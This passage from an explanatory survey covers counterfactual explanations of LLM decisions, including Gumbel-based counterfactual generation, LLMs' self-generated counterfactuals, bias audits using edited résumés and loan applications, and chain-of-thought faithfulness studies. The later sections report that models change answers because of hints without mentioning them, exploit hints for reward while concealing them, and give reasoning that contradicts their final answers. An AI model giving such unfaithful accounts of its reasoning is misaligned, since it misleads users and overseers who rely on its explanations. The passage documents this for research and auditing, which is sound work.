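Suppose another lender runs its model at a temperature of 1. For one application, the logits are 2 for "refuse" and 1 for "approve", which gives a 27% chance of approval. An edit raises the "approve" logit to 1.6 and the chance of approval to 40%. If the original application is refused in one run and the edited application is approved in another, those two runs don't show that the edit changed the decision, because a second run of the original would also have had a 27% chance of approval.

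The simplest remedy is to run both versions many times and compare the frequencies. With ten runs of each, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of the difference is about 21 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 13. With 400 runs of each, it is about 3. For free text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The method estimates how far an edit shifted the distribution of outputs and how likely such a shift would be by chance alone.

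Another remedy is to hold the luck constant. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a procedure known as the Gumbel-max trick. Software adds a random number $u_v$ to the logit $z_v$ of every token $v$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_v \, (z_v + u_v)$$

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. To see what an edit changes, we keep the same random numbers and recompute only the logits. Suppose the lender's software drew 0.3 for "refuse" and 0.9 for "approve". Adding these to the logits gives totals of 2.3 and 1.9, so the model refuses. After the edit, the totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so it approves. Since the random numbers stayed the same, the edit must have caused the change.

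Software generates its random draws from a number called the seed. Fixing the seed may not keep the draws lined up with the same positions in the text, because an edit can change the number of tokens. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at every position. When they changed one token in a model's answer and let the model rewrite the rest, the result stayed closer to the original with the saved draws than with fresh ones.

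They also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama 3, again with eight billion parameters, invent census records, then switched each person's sex and had the model regenerate the text that followed with the same random draws. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to "female", while most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to "male". The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing them would not have revealed this pattern. The sample was small, at 114 invented people.

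Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, recover possible random draws for a text when the original draws weren't saved. They sample random numbers that would have produced the observed text, then replay them in an altered model. In one example, the alteration was an edit to GPT-2's parameters meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. A sentence about the museum's founding in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one about its founding in 1108 by Pope Hadrian, so the edit changed more than the city. The edit also failed often, and 45.4% of the altered sentences about the Louvre still placed it in Paris. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used recovered draws to generate variants of student writing, with a setting for how closely they follow the original.

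In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to holding the random draws fixed. An LLM defines probabilities, and many sampling procedures fit the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals. In the lending example, the Gumbel method turns 18% of refusals into approvals, but another procedure with the same approval rates could turn as many as 55%. We cannot tell from the outputs alone which figure is right. If the software took its seed from the clock, the counterfactual could even depend on the day of the week. Beckers therefore proposes running the model again on the changed prompt.

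The two approaches give different figures for the same refused application:

| What one does after a refusal | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Rerun the original with fresh draws | 27% |
| Rerun the original with the same draws | 0% |
| Run the edited version with fresh draws | 40% |
| Run the edited version with the same draws | 18% |

The low figure in the last row comes from counterfactual stability, a property Chatzi and colleagues wanted, which keeps the original answer unless another answer has become relatively more likely. Beckers points out that this is the wrong preference for explanations, which need edits that change the answer. Suppose an edit counts as an explanation once it gives a refused applicant an even chance of approval. The edit must raise the model's approval rate to 50% with fresh draws but to 63% with fixed draws, because reusing the draws that produced the refusal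 makes another refusal more likely. A search with fixed draws would therefore reject some smaller edits that make approval the more likely answer.

Beckers's approach is better for a decision such as a loan, provided that one also reruns the original prompt and compares the two rates. It needs only black-box access, while the Gumbel method needs control over the sampling or access to the logits. Fixed draws are more useful for long texts, because two fresh runs may differ in nearly every sentence and hide the effect of the edit. Giving several models the same draws can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare them, as *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found.

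### Comparing what agents do

An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in steps, for example by browsing the web. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so an edited instruction can change everything that follows. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) therefore replays the whole episode with the edited instruction and the original random draws, and simulates how the environment would have responded to the new actions.

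Fixed draws can mislead here, because they favour the same token even where it means something else. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. The Gumbel method makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent's original choice was cautious.

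Their method compares the meanings of actions in three steps. It first labels the observed action, here as cautious. It then estimates how likely a cautious action is in the new scene, given that the agent was cautious in the old one. Finally, it divides that probability among the actions that fit the label, in proportion to how likely the model normally is to choose them. Suppose the model would normally pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and only option 2 is bold. If the second step gives a 90% chance of caution, the probabilities become 54%, 10% and 36%. The method needs only black-box access to the model, but it requires many samples.

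An expert can define the labels, or another LLM can find them. In one test, Pona and colleagues had GPT-2 continue Reddit comments after a change to the last token of the prompt. With expert labels for emotions, the most likely emotion differed from the original in 2% of cases, compared with 32% for the Gumbel method. With labels found by an LLM, the figures were 27% and 54%. These results show that the method keeps the meaning stable, as it was designed to, but they are weaker evidence that it correctly predicts what the model would have done, because an edit may really change the emotion.

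The choice of label can hide a bias. In another test, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2's internal numbers to make biographies of men read like biographies of women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the Gumbel method and in 4% with their own method. They count these changes as unwanted side effects, but an auditor checking whether the model links professions to gender needs to see them, and would have to choose a label that leaves the profession free to vary.

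## Counterfactual explanations written by the model itself

A self-generated counterfactual is a counterfactual explanation written by the same model whose answer it explains. It takes only one query, whereas the searches described so far take many queries and usually some software. The refused applicant, or a loan officer on their behalf, could ask the model "What would have had to be different for you to approve this application?" and get a fluent reply within seconds, though the reply may be wrong.

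### Asking and checking

Researchers test such replies in three steps. They first have the model classify an input, such as the application from district B with an income of 45, which it refuses. They then ask the model to change the input so that it would give the other answer. Suppose it raises the income to 50. Finally, they give the changed application to the same model in a new conversation. The invented lender's model refuses again because its threshold in district B is 55, so the counterfactual is invalid.

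The new version has to be tested in a fresh conversation because an LLM's answer depends on all the text in its context. The old conversation contains the refusal and a request for a version that the model would approve, which pushes the model towards "approve" if someone asks there whether the new version passes. When an applicant later applies with an income of 50, the model won't have that history in its context.

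The test checks whether a counterfactual is valid, but not whether it is minimal. Anyone who knows roughly what lenders want could write a valid counterfactual for the refused applicant by raising the income to 100. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe its own decision boundary.

### Measuring how far a model overshoots

To measure minimality, one has to know the smallest change that would have worked, and for ordinary text nobody does. Mayne and colleagues got round this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using three small tables that contain every allowed combination of values:

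| Question for the model | Features | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

They turned each row into a short text and collected the model's answer to each one. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary within the table, so for any row they could look up the closest row with the other answer. They compared the model's explanations only with its own answers, so it didn't matter whether those answers were right about real houses or patients.

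They then asked the model to revise each row so that its answer would have been different. For every valid revision they calculated the excess distance:

$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x'_{\text{model}}) - d(x, x'_{\text{closest}})$$

Here $d$ is Gower's distance, which is 1 between opposite corners of the table. If the lender's model gave an income of 100 as the counterfactual for the refused applicant, the distance would be 0.23. The closest counterfactual, an income of 55, is 0.04 away, so the excess distance would be 0.19.

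The seven models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the prompt set no further conditions, nearly all their counterfactuals were valid but very few were close. The counterfactuals from o3 were valid every time on all three tables, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time. Across all models and tables, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals were the closest possible.

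In a separate run, the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work. It explained Gower's distance and told the model to land just on the other side of its decision boundary. Validity, averaged over the seven models, collapsed:

| Table | No further conditions | Smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% |
| House prices | 96% | 20% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% |

The share of exact closest answers rose, but only to 14.9%. The revisions that worked were very close, with an average excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. This closeness is less impressive because the models tended to make tiny edits in every case, and a tiny edit works only if the original is already next to the boundary. For example, a lender's model that always recommends earning 1 more would be right for an applicant in B with an income of 54 but wrong for one with 45.

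Both kinds of failure matter in practice. In a summary of *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne imagines a model that rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk and would switch to low risk at 110. An explanation that 80 would have changed the rating is true but gives the doctor little information about where the boundary lies. If the explanation instead gives a value just under 135, the doctor might prescribe a drug that lowers the pressure slightly, and the model would still rate the patient as high risk.

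### Simpler explanations for the failure

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how they set up the experiment. They tried 20 wordings of each request on Llama 3.3, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. They also tried three other distance measures. With all four, the share of the model's counterfactuals that were valid fell from 100% to between 12% and 15% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference.

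The models might also have had no stable decision boundary to describe. To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

Another possibility was that the models could not work with Gower's distance. To test this, they had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were right at least 98% of the time, and the other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time. Poor arithmetic may have held back some models, but not o3.

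The remaining possible explanation was that the models are poor at predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 examples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek-R1 model wrote before answering. It compared distances correctly but never considered what it would say about the changed house, and it often wrote as if some other program made the decision. The researchers then gave it a plan that required it to consider at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the overshoot grew slightly.

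Mayne and colleagues suggest that the reason is training, which rewards models for predicting text and giving good answers, but hardly ever for predicting how they would answer in another conversation. In his summary, Mayne says that learning to carry out long tasks may be an exception, because a model may do better at them if it knows its own abilities.

A valid counterfactual that overshoots can still be the starting point of a search for the threshold. If the lender's model suggests an income of 100, the user can repeatedly try a value about halfway between the highest known refusal and the lowest known approval. Fresh queries at 72, 58, 51, 54, 56 and 55 locate the threshold, as long as a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.

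### Larger models and edited texts

Model ability seemed to matter much more in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They then had to make the smallest edit to the text that would change their own answer.

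The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. For film reviews, it was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest, averaged over three kinds of prompt. The share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence for the right answer also rose with model size, from 33% to 50% between the same two models.

One of the prompts asked the model to list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those. It produced the edits that best matched the human markings in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits closest to the original text also in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such prompts make explanations look better to people while making them less valid. A clear example is Qwen 32B on film reviews, where the share of its edits that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 43% to 60%, while its flip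 rate fell from 92% to 82%.

The three largest Qwen models lost validity on both tasks, but the flip rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations. For Llama 8B on film reviews, it rose from 80% to 94%. The results still show that an explanation can become more plausible and less valid at the same time.

### Why ability helped in one study and not the other

The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different ranges of model sizes. Mayne and colleagues tested no model smaller than 27 billion parameters, and Kalyvas and colleagues found most of the improvement below that size. With the plain prompt, Qwen's flip rate on film reviews rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Between 32 and 72 billion, it rose only from 92% to 94%, and on sentence pairs it fell by a percentage point.

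The studies also use different measures. Kalyvas and colleagues recorded how often the answer flipped and how much of the original text survived, but they could not compare an edit with the smallest one that would have worked. If we compare only flip rates, the studies roughly agree, because the models Mayne and colleagues tested almost always produced valid counterfactuals when the size of the edit was not limited.

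But Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, and the large models they tested still flipped their answers in most cases. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word of a review but reverses its meaning, so a short edit can move the text far past the decision boundary. In a table of numbers, a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, so the model has to locate the threshold, and changing the numbers in the right direction is not enough.

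A capable model can edit a review to make it positive using common knowledge of what people consider a positive review. Its own classification relies on the same knowledge, so it needs no information specific to itself. The age at which Llama 3.3 starts to predict that someone earns more than $50,000 isn't common knowledge, so the model would need information about its own behavior to identify it.

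If this is right, self-generated counterfactuals work best when the model decides as a well-informed person would expect, and less well when it has a hidden bias. If asked about the refusal, the invented lender's model would probably recommend a higher income, as a banker might, and leave out the district.

### Medical questions and newer models

Medical exam questions fit this account because a model that knows the medicine can often work out what would change the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. For each question, they picked another answer option and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten case.

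Only 228 of the six models' 900 attempts at a counterfactual (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a Google model for medicine, answered the most questions correctly (87.1%) and also had the highest share of valid counterfactuals (63.3%). For the other five models combined, the share was about 18%. In one of MedGemma's successes, a patient weighing 50 kg needed 1,500 units of the blood thinner heparin. The model changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose to 3,000 units, the target answer. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had to edit a question about a bowel disease so that its own answer would change. It changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman, but still gave the same answer.

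Poor self-knowledge only partly explains the low average. The test was harder than one with two possible answers, because the model had to reach one particular option, which the researchers had chosen only because it came first in the list. It may be impossible to reach some options with a small, realistic change. A counterfactual also counted as valid only if an LLM, usually GPT-4o mini, judged it plausible. GPT-4o mini therefore judged some of its own counterfactuals, and no doctor checked the judgements.

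Two of the six models, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, are newer than any that Mayne et al. or Kalyvas et al. tested. None of the three studies included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is not known whether those would do better.

Newer models also have trouble with the simpler task of naming their main reason. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. They fitted a simple statistical model to each LLM's choices, which predicted about 80% of its new choices. The attribute that the LLM named as most important matched the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may come from the statistical model's errors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations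 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that imperfect explanations can still help people predict a model's answers.

### Asking for the important words

A company may want only a short list of the words that mattered to each decision, for example to keep as a record. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model chooses better words if it also writes a counterfactual and compares it with the original, in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* They relied on earlier findings that LLMs usually write valid counterfactuals when there are only a few possible answers.

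They scored the lists by a decision-changing rate, the share of texts for which the LLM's answer changes after the listed words are replaced. Software blanks out the words, and the LLM fills the blanks to reverse the meaning, then classifies the result. For the refused applicant, blanking out the income or the district would let the LLM reach an approval, but blanking out the years in the job would not.

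Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on 100 texts from each of three collections of reviews. When a model wrote the counterfactual before choosing any words, its word lists matched or beat those from a direct question in all 16 comparisons. When it chose words first and then used the counterfactual to revise them, its lists were worse than those from the direct question in four comparisons, all on short product reviews. Even with the counterfactual first, the gains were small. For single sentences from film reviews, GPT-4o's top word changed the answer 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the direct question, and for short product reviews there was almost no difference. With only 100 texts per collection, chance could account for much of the difference between methods.

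A high rate also doesn't prove that the listed words determined the original answer. The model may fill a blank with a short phrase, so it could replace "phone" with "useless phone" and make a review negative even if "phone" had no influence on the original answer. Tan and colleagues compared their prompting methods with one another but not with randomly chosen words, a comparison that would have shown how often this happens. The rate also depends on the length of the text. Replacing three words listed by GPT-4o changed its answer for about 93% of the product reviews, which averaged 11 words, but for fewer than half of the long film reviews, where the remaining text still expressed the original opinion.

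### Training models to predict their own answers

If models describe their decision boundaries badly because their training doesn't reward accurate descriptions, developers can add training that does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed models a conversation they had taken part in and a proposed edit to the prompt, such as renaming two parameters in a piece of code, and asked whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. The researchers knew the correct answer because they had run both versions of the prompt repeatedly.

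Training on such questions made an 8-billion-parameter and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model much better at predicting the effects of new edits. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that read the same conversations. The researchers also trained two small models, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The models had apparently learned from the examples how a particular LLM behaves, without private access to their own workings.

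A different experiment does suggest a link between a model's explanations and its workings. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if someone removed a cue, such as a hint in an exam question. The explanations used for training described the model's behaviour before this training, but the training slightly changed how it answered. On exam questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although none of its training examples were based on that behaviour. This happened only when the training also kept the model's answers close to the original ones.

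In both experiments, the model is given the edit and only has to predict its effect, which is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the answer. The skill may also be narrow. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to mention inserted words that had changed their answers, but the improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of insertion. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write free explanations, many of the counterfactuals in them were confident, specific and wrong, and they misled strong models that used them to predict answers. Karvonen and colleagues also note that anyone who can query the model doesn't need its prediction about an edit, because they can run the edited prompt.

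## Using edited inputs to find influences the model does not mention

Even if the lender's model leaves the district out of its explanations, an auditor can find out whether the district affects the model's answers by switching it in many applications and comparing the results.

### The average effect of one feature

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model approves application $x$. The auditor takes $n$ applications and makes two versions of each, $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$, which differ only in the district. The estimated average effect of the district is

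$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ p(x_i^A) - p(x_i^B) \right]$$

For the invented lender, $p$ is always 0 or 1. A pair contributes 1 if the income is at least 40 but below 55, and 0 otherwise. Incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 100, so switching the district changes the answer for 15/80 of applicants, or about 19%.

A simpler comparison of approval rates in the two districts can mix the district's effect with that of income. Suppose incomes in B ran only from 20 to 60. The model would then approve 75% of applicants in A and 12.5% in B, a gap of 62.5 percentage points. Changing only the district from B to A for the applicants in B would raise their approval rate to 50%. The district therefore accounts for 37.5 points of the gap, and lower incomes for the other 25.

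Auditors can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the changes. The test ignores pairs with two identical answers and counts the rest in each direction. If the district made no difference, changes would favour A and B equally often. With 53 applications, the auditor should see about ten changes, all in favour of A, and the probability of ten changes in the same direction by chance is 1 in 512. However, the mean is zero if a feature helps some applicants and harms equally many others, so auditors should also report how often the answer changed.

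### What else the edit changes

An auditor can change the district on a form by editing one field, but to vary race or gender, auditors usually change a name, which may carry other information. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that names can signal age, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that the racial signal in names used for audits is mixed with socioeconomic status. If a model marks down names that sound working-class, swapping names can produce a difference that looks like a response to race.

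Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured how much of a gender gap came from the name and how much from other wording. They turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve versions, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the average gap was $899, although on individual résumés the gap could favour either gender.

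But the male and female versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers made all four combinations of name line (name, title and pronouns) and wording for 300 résumés. They averaged the effect of the name line over both wordings, and the effect of the wording over both name lines, so that the two effects add up to the full gap. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, the male name line added 1.47% and the male wording 1.03%, for a total of 2.50%. For GPT-4o-mini, the name line had no significant effect and the wording added about 1%. An auditor who had compared only the complete versions would have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's gender.

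When Keita and colleagues asked four models which ethnic group each version belonged to, the models recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A gap between Black and White versions may therefore partly reflect whether the ethnicity was stated.

Changing too little is also a risk. In a Singaporean experiment with résumés without names, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) found that models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and that hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. If an auditor changes only the name on a résumé that includes such details, those details may contradict the new name.

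No single cue represents a whole group either. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that, across 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways, and that the choice of cue affected even the direction of the measured bias. The form of the question also matters, as Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rate candidates instead of ranking them made about as much difference as the candidates' names did.

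### Hints that change the answer

Once auditors know that a feature changes a model's answers, they can check whether the model's explanations mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer, and read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues.

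In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with two models trained to reason at length. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes their experiment and extends it to twelve open models. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to one option. If it switches to that option, the hint counts as an influence, and a judge checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The six kinds of hint include a professor's opinion, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, and a key obtained through unauthorised access.

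In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still be incomplete. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

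Young's rates were higher, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made the models more likely to mention them, and the provider may have updated DeepSeek-R1 between the two studies. The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged the unauthorised key in 79.4% of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

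These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the hint that gave a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% when another LLM judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It was 97.3% with a procedure that first searched for key phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Some unacknowledged hints may also have had no influence. All hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that switched at random from the right answer to a wrong one would choose the hinted option about one time in three.

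How much of the model's output the user sees matters at least as much. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which twelve open models changed their answer to match a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in the chain of thought but not in the final answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A loan applicant who receives only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements that a lender with the full text could find.

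### Editing the reasoning instead of the input

Even when a chain of thought mentions an influence, the rest of it may have little to do with the answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this by keeping the question the same and editing the reasoning. They wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer, placed it at the start of the model's chain of thought, and let the model continue. The benchmark has 7,186 items, ranging from mathematics and code to legal questions.

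An output passed if the inserted argument changed either the model's answer or the position taken in its reasoning, and if the text was coherent both with and without the insertion. To pass, a model that abandoned the flawed argument therefore had to say what was wrong with it. Han and colleagues counted only items where the inserted argument contradicted the model's own view, because an argument the model already agreed with could leave the answer unchanged whether or not it had any influence.

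Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the outputs failed. Qwen3-32B did best, with a pass rate of 73%, and Magistral-Small did worst, with 26%. The average pass rate was 70% for legal questions, 28% for mathematics and 24% for code. Most failures came from incoherence. Typically, the model accepted the flawed step in its text but still gave the right final answer, without explaining the correction.

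A silent correction is better than a faithful mistake for someone who only wants the right answer, but it is bad for oversight because the written reasoning supports a different answer from the one given. Training may contribute to the problem. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly rewards the final answer and the format, so it doesn't train the reasoning to agree with the answer.

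### Scoring explanations against measured effects

The hint experiments test one inserted cue at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations with the effects of everything in a question. Its first example has two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

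To do this systematically, they have a second LLM list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of concept $C$ on the answer $Y$ is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $V$ contains the other values $C$ could take, and $x_{C \to v}$ is the question after changing $C$ to $v$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. An edit that raises the chance of approval from 27% to 40% has a divergence of 0.04. The researchers also record how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these citation rates. It is 1 if the rates rise exactly in line with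 the effects and negative if the explanations mostly cite concepts with little effect.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 ambiguous questions meant to reveal social bias, collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking could be due to chance. On 30 medical exam questions the models scored lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 in the same order. In one case, about a young woman with an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10.

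The influences a model leaves unmentioned are not always prejudices. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, it often named the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, yet the explanations never cited it. They attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups.

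Explanations can also score high while leaving out a bias. Suppose the invented lender's letters always cite income and never the district or years in the job. For simplicity, let a feature's effect be how often the answer changes when we switch the district or give another feature a random new value. For the 81% of applicants whose answer does not depend on the district, only income has an effect, so the letters score 1. For the refused applicant, a random new income changes the answer 56% of the time and switching the district always changes it, so the score is 0.07. The average over all applicants is still 0.77. Matton and colleagues therefore treat the pattern of omissions as at least as important as the score.

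### Searching for influences nobody has suggested

All these tests need someone to choose which feature to edit. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the edits for testing LLMs that grade other models' answers, but they tested only twelve biases named in advance, such as a preference for longer answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) also automated the choice of features.

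Their program groups the inputs by similarity and shows an LLM 30 examples. The LLM suggests features that might affect decisions and describes how to add or remove each one. A second check discards features whose edits change too much else, which removed 42% of the suggestions. The program then runs the remaining pairs of inputs through the model in growing batches, applies McNemar's test, and drops features that are unlikely to reach significance. Testing more features makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold becomes stricter. With 50 features, each would need a p-value below 0.1% instead of the usual 5%. The program reports a feature only if the model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

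Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions. In 2,500 invented loan applications, adding a sentence about a minority religion instead of a majority one raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. The method also found influences that an audit limited to race and gender would have missed. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 points higher when the loan application had a formal tone, and QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4.0 points higher for candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job did not require it.

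All the unmentioned gender effects they found favoured women, whereas the salary estimates collected by Keita and colleagues favoured men. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, edits and decisions were different, but they show that a bias measured on one kind of output may not carry over to another.

Under the 30% rule, a feature counts as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan, so the program dropped many features for that model. If the invented lender's model wrote that the district played no part in its decision, the program would treat the district as mentioned, even though a false denial misleads an applicant more than silence does.

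The search is also limited to what the LLM suggests. It would probably suggest the district, which has its own field on the form, but it would be less likely to suggest the order of the fields or a particular phrase. Arcuschin and colleagues let people add their own suggestions. When they ran the search five times on one model, it did not find exactly the same features each time. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden influences, especially small ones.

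### Chains of edits

Editing one feature at a time measures each feature's effect but does not show how the features depend on one another. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) aims to map all of these dependencies in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The model first classifies a set of texts. It then lists concepts that separate the classes and labels which classes each concept supports in each text. In a diagnosis task, for example, sensitivity to light might support migraine.

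The next phase produces more data through repeated edits. The model rewrites a text to change one concept, for example by removing the patient's sensitivity to light, and then edits the result. A rewrite is added to the data only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds, with one attempted edit per concept in each round. An algorithm then infers the arrows from all the accepted texts.

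Chains can supply combinations that are rare in real data. Only about 2% of the invented lender's applicants live in B and have an income between 40 and 55, so ordinary applications contain few cases where the lender rejects someone because they live in B. The auditor can create as many of these cases as they want by editing applications.

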